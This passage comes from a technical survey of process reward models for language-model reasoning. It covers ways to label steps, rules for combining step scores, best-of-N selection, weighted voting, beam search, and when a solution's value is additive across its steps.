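Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. If the scorer predicts a success chance of exactly 0.25, the probability of that count is 0.225 and the loss is 1.49. If it predicts exactly 0.5, the probability is 0.028 and the loss is 3.58. If it predicts a uniform distribution over chances from 0 to 1 (mean 0.5, $\kappa = 2$), the probability is 0.059 and the loss is 2.83. The loss is therefore lower for an uncertain prediction than for a confident wrong one, but lowest for a confident correct one. Another term in the loss penalises high concentration when the mean is far from the observed ratio.

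For a fixed $N$, ordinary training already fits the count $K$, because cross-entropy against $K/N$ differs from the negative log-probability of the count under a binomial distribution only by a constant factor and a constant term. The paper's criticism that ordinary training treats the ratio as the true probability is therefore only partly fair. However, ordinary training has no $\kappa$, so the scorer cannot indicate uncertainty.

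When choosing one of 16 solutions to a problem with images, the new scorers picked a correct one more often than standard scorers did, by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average across four base models. They also used the concentration to mark down solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come from the loss alone.

### A language model as judge

A judge model reads the solution and marks which steps are wrong, so it can label steps even when nobody knows the final answer. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the judge. Tested directly on ProcessBench, it reached an F1 of 61.2. The smaller scorer trained on a judge's labels reached only 46.5, but it takes much less compute to run.

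One possible reason is that an ordinary scorer has to give its verdict at once. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a scorer that writes out an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it, runs the program, reads the output, and only then answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" is the score. The training is ordinary next-token prediction on worked examples. If $c_t$ stands for the prefix with all earlier checks, $v_t$ for the written check of step $t$ and $y_t$ for the verdict, the loss for one step is in essence

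$$L = -\log p(v_t \mid c_t) - \log p(y_t \mid c_t, v_t).$$

A plain scorer of this type has only a verdict term, with no written check to condition on.

Zhao and colleagues labelled steps from rollouts but used a different rule to turn counts into labels. They had noticed that many wrong steps had a success rate above zero, so they divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it and called the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. In the seating problem, "4 × 6 = 26" lowers the success rate from 0.90 to 0.20. The ratio is 0.22, so the step is labelled wrong, although a hard label would probably have marked it correct.

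This rule gave an F1 of 75.2, against 73.2 for hard labels. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 gave only 72.3. Sampling noise may explain the lower score, since a harmless step leaves the true chance unchanged, but noise will often push its measured ratio slightly below 1.

The researchers also used more rollouts on harder problems, up to 128 per step. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the analyses and programs. They discarded about half of the solutions because the labels from the rollouts and from a judge differed on at least one step. This left 23,000 examples.

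On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 when it averaged eight. A scorer trained on the same data without the written checks scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning in words, since a version trained without code scored 78.8 with eight checks.

Used directly as a judge, QwQ-32B scored 83.7, higher than the 82.6 that the largest GenPRM reached with eight checks per step. So GenPRM is best seen as a way to give a smaller model much of a large judge's ability. Even the small version is slow compared with an ordinary scorer, which reads a solution once and writes nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that with little compute, it was better to generate more solutions and take a majority vote.

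### Training on final answers only

Learning step scores from final answers alone would be convenient because final answers are easy to check, but it requires a rule that relates the unknown step scores to a single label for whether the whole solution succeeded. The developer must choose whether the rule adds the step scores or uses the lowest one, and that choice becomes part of the training loss.

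The implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues adds. Jia and colleagues, who retrained it for comparison, describe its reward as a log-ratio between two language models. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the other is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum over steps:

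$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}.$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the whole solution, $s_t$ a step and $\beta$ a constant, 0.05 in their runs. Training converts the total $r(y)$ into a probability and applies cross-entropy with the final-answer label. After training, each term of the sum serves as the score of its step, so the method gets step scores without any step labels.

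Jia and colleagues object that summing step scores gives every step equal credit. If a solution is wrong, training lowers the scores of a false multiplication and a harmless opening line equally. They conclude that such a scorer can't tell wrong steps from the sound ones before them.

That is an overstatement, because training covers many solutions. "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each" appears in both right and wrong solutions, so the upward and downward training updates for it largely cancel out, while "4 × 6 = 26" appears almost only in wrong ones. But this is a slow, indirect way to find errors, and it works poorly for the opening steps of solutions to hard problems, because those solutions mostly fail whether or not the opening steps are sound.

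Jia and colleagues build the weakest-link rule into the loss instead. Their scorer outputs $p_t$, the probability that the prefix up to step $t$ contains an error, so a high score is bad here. They first used the largest $p_t$ to predict whether the whole solution was wrong. The F1 on one ProcessBench set rose early in training and then collapsed, and the scorer ended up assigning near-zero values to every prefix except the last.

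Maximum pooling fails because the prefixes are nested. The last prefix is the complete solution, so a scorer that judges only that one correctly can have the lowest possible loss. For the wrong solution to the seating problem, the true labels of the three prefixes are 0, 1 and 1. The scores 0, 0 and 1 have the same maximum, so they give the same loss. Since only the largest score affects the loss, training never corrects a missed error in the middle, and the result is an outcome reward model.

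Their replacement is a weighted sum in which higher error probabilities get larger weights:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between $\hat{p}$ and the final-answer label, which is 1 for a wrong answer. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the rule approaches the maximum of the scores, and when $\alpha$ is very large, it approaches their plain average. The calculation for the three-step solution follows.

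| Scores of the three prefixes | Maximum | Weighted sum, $\alpha = 1$ | Weighted sum, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (only the last flagged) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0, 1, 1 (the true labels) | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the answer is wrong, the target is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the true labels now do better than the scores that ignore the middle step. Flagging every step would do better still on this solution, but the correct solutions that start with the same line counteract this, because every score in them should be 0.

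Choosing the temperature $\alpha$ involves a trade-off. Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels are the unique best solution if $\alpha$ is small enough, under a condition on how often sound prefixes occur in wrong solutions. But a small $\alpha$ also brings back the problem with the maximum, as the last column suggests. With a large $\alpha$, training can push even a perfect scorer away from the true labels. For example, if a ten-step solution goes wrong only in the last step, a perfect scorer gets $\hat{p} = 0.23$ at $\alpha = 1$, and training will push up the scores of the nine sound prefixes.

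They trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions with the step labels removed. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, their method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method was PQM, at 38.1, which learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The implicit PRM reached 32.5. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their method's lead was larger, at 37.6 against 30.9 for the implicit PRM and 30.2 for PQM.

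The lead on the larger model is less solid than the four-set average suggests, because the researchers chose $\alpha = 1$ for its F1 on the MATH problems, one of the four sets, where it scored best. They also used those problems to set the score thresholds for PQM and the implicit PRM. Without MATH, their method averages 37.3 and PQM averages 36.2, and PQM scored higher on both olympiad sets.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the weakest-link rule. All the $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so at $\alpha = 1$ no weight can be more than 2.72 times another, which makes the pooling closer to an average than to a maximum. The experiment does show that giving slightly more weight to the worst prefix locates errors better than the implicit PRM's sum, but the two methods differ in more than the pooling.

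The method did better with cleaner labels. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, kept only whether a person had found an error anywhere in each one, and trained a newer base model on them with $\alpha = 0.2$. The average F1 was 64.3, close to that of a scorer trained on the full step labels. When they replaced a fifth of the sound solutions with faulty ones labelled as sound, the F1 fell only to 62.0. Lucky answers therefore can't explain much of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3, and the different solutions and base model probably matter more.

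On a collection covering 14 subjects, including law and health, the method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for step labels. The whole-solution labels here also came from existing step labels, so the test doesn't show how well final answers alone would work outside mathematics.

### Choosing a source

Human labels have the best record for locating errors. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the scorer trained on human labels did best with less than a third as many solutions. Its labels came from PRM800K, which covers only MATH problems, yet it also ranked first on both of the harder olympiad sets. Human labelling doesn't require a known final answer, but it is expensive, and the expense recurs when a new model starts making mistakes that the old solutions don't contain.

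Rollouts suit a developer who has checkable answers and wants to know which partial solutions are worth continuing. The completer's influence on the label is an advantage here, provided that the completer resembles the model that will continue the solutions. Luo and colleagues concede that the method can't handle open-ended tasks, because there is no answer to compare the rollouts with.

A judge can work on those tasks, and a strong one beats most trained scorers on ProcessBench. But its labels can't correct its own blind spots, and a scorer trained on those labels will tend to share the blind spots. The filter used by Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues partly guards against this, since rollouts and judges fail for different reasons. But it again requires known answers, and it may remove the hardest cases, on which rollouts and judges are most likely to disagree.

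Training on final answers needs no labellers, no judge and no rollouts beyond the solutions themselves. Jia and colleagues suggest that this makes it practical to retrain the scorer repeatedly as reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the explanations, though they haven't yet tried it.

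## Combining the step scores and selecting an explanation

A step scorer returns eight numbers for an eight-step solution, but a developer who wants to rank solutions needs one number for each. Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the scores of a solution's $T$ steps, each between 0 and 1. The simplest ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_t r_t, \qquad R_{\text{last}} = r_T.$$

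Suppose a scorer has rated each step of three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has four steps, all scored 0.95. Solution B has eight steps, with the third scored 0.30 and the other seven scored 0.99. Solution C has two steps, scored 0.90 and 0.92.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.80 | 7.23 | 1.82 | B |
| Mean | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.910 | A |
| Product | 0.815 | 0.280 | 0.828 | C |
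| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | A |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | B |

Each of the three solutions wins under at least one rule, although the step scores never change.

The sum makes sense if every step has some value of its own that no later step can take away. B has the highest sum even though its third step, which adds 0.30, is probably wrong. Taking the mean removes the reward for length, but good steps can still make up for a bad one, so B scores almost the same as C. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so a solution with one step at 0.30 ties with one that has five such steps.

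The last-step rule works only if the last score reflects everything that matters from the earlier steps. Whether 0.99 is the right score for B depends on what the scores measure. If they measure the validity of each step, B may have made a mistake in its third step and then reasoned correctly from a false number, so the last score doesn't show whether the answer is right. If they measure the chance of a right final answer, B has probably recovered from its mistake, and 0.99 is the number to use. If they measure whether the text so far is free of errors, a jump from 0.30 to 0.99 makes sense only if the later steps led the scorer to treat the third step as correct.

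scorio, a software library with tools for choosing among several solutions, uses the last step by default. It also offers the mean, the product and the minimum, and it includes the maximum "for completeness". It has no sum. The maximum is hard to defend for reasoning, since one excellent step would be enough to win.

### How length affects the ranking

Adding the step scores rewards length, as the padded solution in the first section showed. Multiplying them tends to penalize length, so a hundred-step solution with every step scored 0.99 gets 0.37 and ranks below a one-line guess scored 0.40.

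The product's tendency to favor short solutions is partly justified. If the scores of 0.99 are accurate, the hundred-step solution has a 63% chance of containing an error. The tendency becomes a bias when the scorer gives 0.99 to steps that can't be wrong, such as copying a number from the question. Each of those steps lowers the solution's score by 1% without adding any risk of error.

A developer can remove this effect by taking the $T$-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean. A then has the highest score at 0.950, ahead of C at 0.910 and B at 0.853. But the root also makes a fatal error harder to detect from the score. A solution with ninety-nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.946, almost as high as A's.

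Long solutions tend to score lower under the minimum, even though it has no explicit term for length, because each extra step is another chance for the scorer to wrongly reject a sound step. The same problem arises in fact-checking when a text is split into many small claims.

The ranking can also depend on how the developer divides the text into steps. Suppose the developer merges A's four steps into two, each containing two of the original steps, and a consistent scorer gives each new step 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The product stays at 0.815, but A's mean drops from 0.950 to 0.9025, which puts A behind both B and C even though its text is unchanged. Of the five rules, only the product is unaffected by how the text is divided, and only if the scores behave like conditional probabilities.

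### A small difference on MATH

Lightman and colleagues compared the product of the step scores with their minimum when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. They also tried counting neutral steps, such as correct remarks that make no progress, as positive and as negative.

| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| As negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

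The best and worst combinations differ by four problems out of 500, too few to show that either rule is better. The pattern is plausible, though, because when neutral steps count as negative, every harmless remark lowers the product, while the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step. Lightman and colleagues chose the product with neutral steps counted as positive, and noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

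The choice of rule probably mattered little because there were so many candidates. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the best ones are likely to have high scores at every step, and such solutions do well under both rules. The comparison used solutions of moderate length and a large scorer trained on human labels, so we can't tell from it what happens when the labels are worse or the explanations much longer. It also didn't test the sum, the mean or the last step's score.

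### Longer explanations and other subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested scorers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 categories, including law, history and health. They used 5,750 questions for training and 2,063 for testing, with up to 128 explanations for each test question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations, and a 70-billion-parameter one labelled their steps.

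They compared four kinds of scorer built on the same base models:

- A **direct outcome scorer** gives the whole explanation a number straight away.
- A **direct step scorer** gives each step a number, and the minimum becomes the overall score.
- A **written outcome scorer** writes out a check of the explanation before giving a verdict on its answer.
- A **written step scorer** checks the steps one by one, stops at the first error it finds, and then gives a verdict on the whole.

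As in GenPRM, the written scorers' score is the probability of "yes", here averaged over ten sampled checks.

In a separate test on mathematics with human step labels, the direct step scorer beat the direct outcome scorer, in line with earlier work at OpenAI. The written scorers did better than the direct ones, with the written outcome scorer slightly ahead of the written step scorer. But across the 14 categories, the direct step scorer did no better than the direct outcome scorer, the written step scorer wasn't competitive, and the written outcome scorer did best overall. The same pattern appeared when other models wrote the explanations.

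Lee and colleagues blame part of this on combining scores over many steps, and they offer a proof. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat{u}_t$ be the scorer's estimate. If the overall score is the product, its error on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the errors at the steps:

$$\Delta = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat{u}_t - \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} u_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right).$$

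They assume that the error at each step has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and that errors at different steps cancel one another only to a limited extent, measured by $\gamma$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T,$$

so if $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For example, suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05. After four steps the standard deviation of the total is 0.10, which corresponds to an overall score about 10% too high or too low. After a hundred steps it is 0.50, or a factor of about 1.65.

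The algebra is correct, but the proof doesn't fully support the paper's argument. It assumes that the variance of an outcome scorer's error has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the explanation's length. Most of the contrast between the two kinds of scorer comes from this assumption, but a long explanation could well be harder to judge as a whole too. The proof also concerns the product of the step scores, whereas the direct step scorer in the experiments used the minimum, where errors don't add up in this way.

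The experimental evidence is mixed as well. When Lee and colleagues sorted explanations by number of steps, the step scorers got worse at predicting whether the final answer was right, compared with the outcome scorers. They also calculated, across the categories, how the average number of steps correlated with each scorer's improvement over a majority vote:

| Scorer | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
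| Direct outcome | 0.316 |
| Direct step | −0.058 |
| Written outcome | 0.399 |
| Written step | −0.608 |

With only 14 categories, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only the written step scorer's correlation is that large. The direct step scorer's is practically zero.

The −0.608 correlation with length has another explanation. To build training data for the written step scorer, the researchers kept a written check only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels up to the first error. Checks of long explanations rarely passed this filter, so the scorer trained mostly on short ones. Its improvement had a correlation of −0.625 with the size of the resulting length mismatch between training and test explanations, about as strong as the correlation with length. The step labels were also noisy. When the researchers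 deliberately corrupted human labels in mathematics, the direct step scorer performed much worse, which suggests that machine-made labels may account for part of its weak performance in other subjects.

Step scorers often rejected explanations that contained an error but ended with the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions. A larger base model helped the outcome scorers on these cases but made the step scorers worse. Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as recoveries from a mistake, though some could equally be lucky guesses. They measured whether each scorer predicted the final answer, so a step scorer was penalised for correctly detecting a false step.

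To check whether the outcome scorers had simply memorised the answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other explanations and left the last step unchanged. The scorers did much worse, so they must have been using the reasoning in some way.

The study gives good reason not to assume that a step scorer will beat an outcome scorer outside mathematics. It gives weaker evidence that the combination rule is the cause when a step scorer does no better, because label quality and training length varied along with the rule.

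### Learning the weights

Instead of choosing a fixed rule, a developer can learn from data how much each part should count. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, did this for qualities of a whole response, not for steps. They asked a language model to score each response on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and added the response's length as another feature. The overall score is a weighted sum,

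$$R(y) = \sum_{c} \lambda_c\, r_c(y),$$

where $r_c(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on feature $c$, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Logistic regression finds the weights $\lambda_c$ from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The predicted probability that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}.$$

When GPT-3.5 scored the features of conversations with an AI assistant, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. These weights are easy to inspect, but any weighted sum can let strengths in some features outweigh a serious fault in another. For example, a response one standard deviation above average in helpfulness and detail, two below average in factuality and average in everything else gets 0.246 + 0.235 − 2 × 0.187 = 0.107, which still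 ranks it above the average response.

The method nevertheless selected better responses than an ordinary preference model, which gives a single score to the whole response. The researchers used each model to choose the best of 16 responses and asked Claude 2 to compare that response with one picked at random. With the same 3-billion-parameter base model, the weighted features won 74.2% of comparisons and the ordinary model won 58.8%. Using GPT-3.5 to score the features raised their win rate to 81.0%. On StackExchange questions, the weighted features with the 3-billion-parameter model won 58.0% and the ordinary model won 56.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

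Having only 14 weights also made the scores more stable, because so few weights have little capacity to fit noise in the data. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data and used one of each pair to select the best of up to 256 responses. The two ordinary models increasingly disagreed about the best response as the number of responses grew, while the two weighted-feature models remained in close agreement.

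This approach doesn't transfer directly to steps. Factuality means the same thing for every response, but the third step of one solution doesn't correspond to the third step of another, so a fixed weight for "step three" would be meaningless. The weights have to depend on the content of the steps.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, calculate such weights for sentences. Their model first gives a score $v_i$ to the text up to the end of sentence $i$. The score of the sentence itself is the change it makes,

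$$\hat{r}_i = v_i - v_{i-1},$$

and the overall score is $\sum_i w_i \hat{r}_i$. If all the weights are the same constant, the intermediate terms cancel. Say the running scores are 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The three sentences then get 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, which add up to 0.4, the final running score. The middle values have no effect on the total, so training on whole responses would never teach the model how to divide the credit. This is why Qiu and colleagues let the weights vary.

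They use an attention mechanism. The model produces a vector $q$ that represents the complete response and a vector $k_i$ for the text up to sentence $i$, and sets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}.$$

A sentence gets a large weight when the model's vector for the text up to that point is similar to its vector for the complete response. The model learns the vectors and the running scores together from pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred.

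On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 such pairs, the sentence model identified the preferred response 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a model that scored only whole responses and 76.4% for one that scored single tokens. Its lead was largest on reasoning tasks, where it reached 88.9%, compared with 81.8% for the whole-response model and 84.4% for the token model. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered the sentence model's overall result to 78.0%, the same as the whole-response model's.

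The sentences do not contribute independently, although the formula looks additive. Each weight depends on the complete response through $q$, and the weights share a common denominator, so rewriting one sentence can change how much all the others count. Unlike weights on 14 named features, these weights also don't show what matters in general, so a user has to check them again for every response.

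### Choosing among complete explanations

The most direct way to use the overall scores is best-of-N selection, also called reranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so taking the logarithm or the square of every score would not change which explanation is selected.

Reranking can use any rule for combining step scores. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, in English and ten other languages. With solutions from a DeepSeek model, a scorer trained in seven languages reached 51.3% accuracy across all 11 languages, compared with 50.2% for one trained only in English. Averaging was workable, but they didn't test other rules, so the result doesn't show whether it is the best choice.

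Reranking can find a right answer that the model almost never produces. Lightman and colleagues give a hand-picked example, a trigonometry problem that their model solved in about 0.1% of attempts. Only a couple of the 1,860 solutions can have been right, and the step scorer ranked a right one first. But a larger $N$ also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong solution. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as $N$ increased, while the step scorer did not.

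Score-weighted voting reduces the dependence on a single solution. It adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} R_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the answer of solution $i$ and $R_i$ its overall score. If A and B from the table agree on an answer and C gives a different one, reranking by the product chooses C's answer. In a weighted vote, A and B together have 0.815 + 0.280 = 1.09 against C's 0.828, so their answer wins.

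The size of the scores now matters as well as their order. Two solutions with the same answer and scores of 0.5 outvote one at 0.9, but if the developer squares the scores first, the single solution wins by 0.81 to 0.50. Any length bias in the rule for combining step scores also biases the vote. If the rule sums the step scores, a rambling solution gets several times the voting weight of a concise one.

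Weighted voting can also reject a correct answer that few solutions reach. Two correct solutions scored at 0.95 each total 1.90, so they lose to a hundred solutions that share a wrong answer and score 0.02 each, for a total of 2.00. Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting with their strong step scorer and saw no noticeable improvement over reranking. It should help more when the scorer is weak, since the count of matching answers then adds information that the scorer lacks. Voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. It also selects only an answer, so a developer who wants an explanation still has to choose one from the solutions that reached that answer.

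### Choosing while the explanation is being written

Beam search applies the scorer before the explanations are complete. The developer keeps a small number of partial explanations, has the language model write several possible next steps for each, scores the results, and keeps the best few for the next round. If the developer keeps two partial explanations and generates four continuations of each, every round produces eight candidates. Ten rounds require 80 new steps, the same number as eight complete ten-step solutions, but beam search uses most of those steps to extend openings that look promising.

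Keeping more than one partial explanation prevents some short-sighted choices. In the first section's example, choosing one step at a time discarded the opening with the better continuation. A beam of two keeps both openings, and the one with the better continuation ranks first after the next step. But a beam can soon fill up with slight variations of the same opening, which limits this protection.

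In beam search, all candidates have the same number of steps in each round, so a preference for long or short explanations does little harm until some candidates finish before others. What the score measures matters more, because a search that scores only correctness will keep a partial explanation that restates the question again and again. Lightman and colleagues had this problem when they first collected labels. People judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that hardly advanced the problem, and the researchers switched to labelling complete solutions. The chance of a right final answer is a more suitable score for beam search, and only the latest value is needed because it already takes account of the earlier steps.

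The most ambitious procedure assembles a new explanation from the best steps of several existing ones. With sixteen explanations of eight steps each, there are $16^8$, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill the eight positions. A step's score after one prefix may be wrong after another, and steps from different solutions may not fit together at all, so the developer can't rely on simply picking the highest-scoring step at each position.

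A safer version builds the explanation from left to right. At each position, the scorer rates the candidate steps again, given the text assembled so far. For the sixteen explanations, this takes 16 × 8 = 128 new scores. The procedure is close to beam search with a beam of one, except that the candidate steps come from finished explanations and may refer to numbers or symbols missing from the new text. Beam search avoids this problem because the language model generates each step from the prefix that precedes it.

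### Matching the rule to the use

If each score estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the natural choice for a mathematical solution in which one false step ruins the argument. The minimum is a reasonable alternative when the explanations differ greatly in length or contain many trivial steps, since it doesn't penalize every additional step. When the scores predict whether the final answer will be correct, the last step's score is the better choice for complete solutions.

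The mean suits cases where faults are local, such as a list of separate recommendations that stays useful even if one item is poor. In a proof, it penalizes a faulty step too little. The plain sum of positive scores suits selection only when each additional correct step has value in itself, for example when a user wants as many relevant findings as possible. Even then, false or useless steps should have negative scores. If there are enough human comparisons to train on, learned weights can replace the choice between these rules, but this adds another model that can be wrong.

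Lee and colleagues recommend an outcome scorer for long explanations that often correct themselves, preferably one that writes out its check if there is enough compute. They recommend the direct step scorer for short explanations with clean labels when time is limited. A developer who already has step scores can try all five rules on a few hundred problems with known answers without rerunning the scorer.

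## When the whole is the sum of its steps, and when it is not

If the value of an explanation is the sum of separate step values, replacing one step with another version changes the total by the same amount, whatever the other steps are. This gives a simple test. Take two steps with two versions each, $a$ or $a'$ for the first and $b$ or $b'$ for the second, and let $R$ be the value of the whole. If $R(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$, then

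$$R(a,b) - R(a,b') - R(a',b) + R(a',b') = 0,$$

because each of $f(a)$, $f(a')$, $g(b)$ and $g(b')$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The converse holds too. For a longer explanation whose step versions combine freely, $R$ is a sum of isolated step scores exactly when this difference is zero for every pair of positions, whatever the remaining steps are.

### The price of a coat

Suppose a model is asked for the pre-tax price of a coat that costs 110 including 10% tax. It might start by defining $x$ as either the price before tax or the price with tax, and it might finish with either "the answer is $x$" or "the answer is $x/1.1$".

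| | "The answer is $x$" | "The answer is $x/1.1$" |
|---|---|---|
| "$x$ is the price before tax, so $x = 100$" | 100, right | 90.91, wrong |
| "$x$ is the price with tax, so $x = 110$" | 110, wrong | 100, right |

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the value isn't additive. Each version of each step leads to a right answer in one pairing and a wrong answer in the other, so all four versions average 0.5. The best additive approximation therefore gives every solution the same score.

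If the second step is scored without reference to the first, no choice of step scores can even rank the solutions correctly. "The answer is $x$" must score higher than "the answer is $x/1.1$" when the first step defines $x$ as the price before tax, and lower when it defines $x$ as the price with tax. Multiplying the scores or taking their minimum leads to the same contradiction, as does any other rule under which a higher step score never lowers the total.

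If the scorer reads the first step before scoring the second, the problem goes away and the developer can still add up the step scores. Either opening gets 0.5, and the second step adds 0.5 if it fits the opening and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. The totals are then 1 and 0, as they should be. Any score for a whole explanation can be written as a sum in this way, by crediting each step with the change it makes to a running score. We therefore learn very little about an explanation from the fact that its value is a sum of step scores, unless each step was scored in isolation.

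Choices like the meaning of $x$ are common in written reasoning. A solution may measure in metres or centimetres, count from zero or one, or treat upward as positive or negative, and later steps have to match that choice. Mismatches can be hard to notice in average results. Suppose a model uses the two definitions of $x$ equally often and matches the second step to the first 95% of the time. Each of the four step versions then appears in correct solutions 95% of the time, so a scorer that sees each step in isolation gives all four 0.95. Those scores are accurate on average, but they don't help find the 5% of solutions that are wrong.

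A nonzero difference isn't always this serious. Suppose each of two steps has a good version that is correct with probability 0.9 and a poor one that is correct with probability 0.5, independently of the other step. The probabilities that both steps are correct are 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, so the difference is 0.16. It becomes zero if the developer takes logarithms of these probabilities first, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The good version of each step is also better whichever version of the other step it is paired with. In the coat problem, the better version depends on the pairing, and no rescaling of $R$ can remove that dependence.

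### Where adding is exact

By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability that every step is correct equals the sum of each step's log-probability of being correct, given that the earlier steps are correct. In the coat problem, both openings are correct, so the first term is $\log 1 = 0$. The second term is also 0 if the steps match, and $\log 0$, or minus infinity, if they don't.

*Linking Process to Outcome* describes a scorer built on the chain rule. It predicts $h(t)$, the chance that the reasoning first goes wrong at step $t$ if it was sound until then. The chance that the whole solution is sound, and the chance that it first goes wrong at step $z$, are then

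$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad p(z) = h(z) \prod_{t<z} \big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

If the predicted error probabilities for three steps are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, the solution has a 0.65 chance of being sound and a 0.29 chance of first going wrong at the second step. Training raises $S(T)$ for solutions with a right answer. For the others, it lowers $S(T)$ and raises $p(z)$ at the known error step. The two goals are compatible because the probabilities of no error and of a first error at each step add up to 1.

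Chances of a right final answer follow a different exact sum. If $q_t$ is that chance after step $t$, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} = \log \frac{q_T}{q_0}.$$

Once the solution is complete, the last score, $q_T$, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the sum of the ratios adds no information to it. The ratios are useful earlier, for deciding which partial solutions to continue.

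The product of the values $q_t$ has no meaningful interpretation. Feng and colleagues compared multiplication with other rules for combining step scores on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. When the scores estimated the chance of success, the product did badly in every setting, the minimum did better, and the last score alone did best. With a scorer trained on human judgements of correctness, the minimum did best overall, the product was about as good, and using only the last score brought no advantage.

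### What separate probabilities leave open

The chain rule needs the probability of each step given the earlier ones. A scorer that judges steps separately supplies only $p_t$, the probability that step $t$ is correct taken by itself. These numbers don't determine the chance that all the steps are correct, but they do limit it:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all correct}) \;\le\; \min_t p_t.$$

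Suppose there are a hundred solutions of ten steps each, and each step is correct 95% of the time. Each step is then wrong in five solutions. If no solution contains more than one error, fifty solutions are faulty and the chance that a whole solution is correct is 0.50. If the same five solutions contain all the errors, that chance is 0.95. If the errors are independent, it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60.

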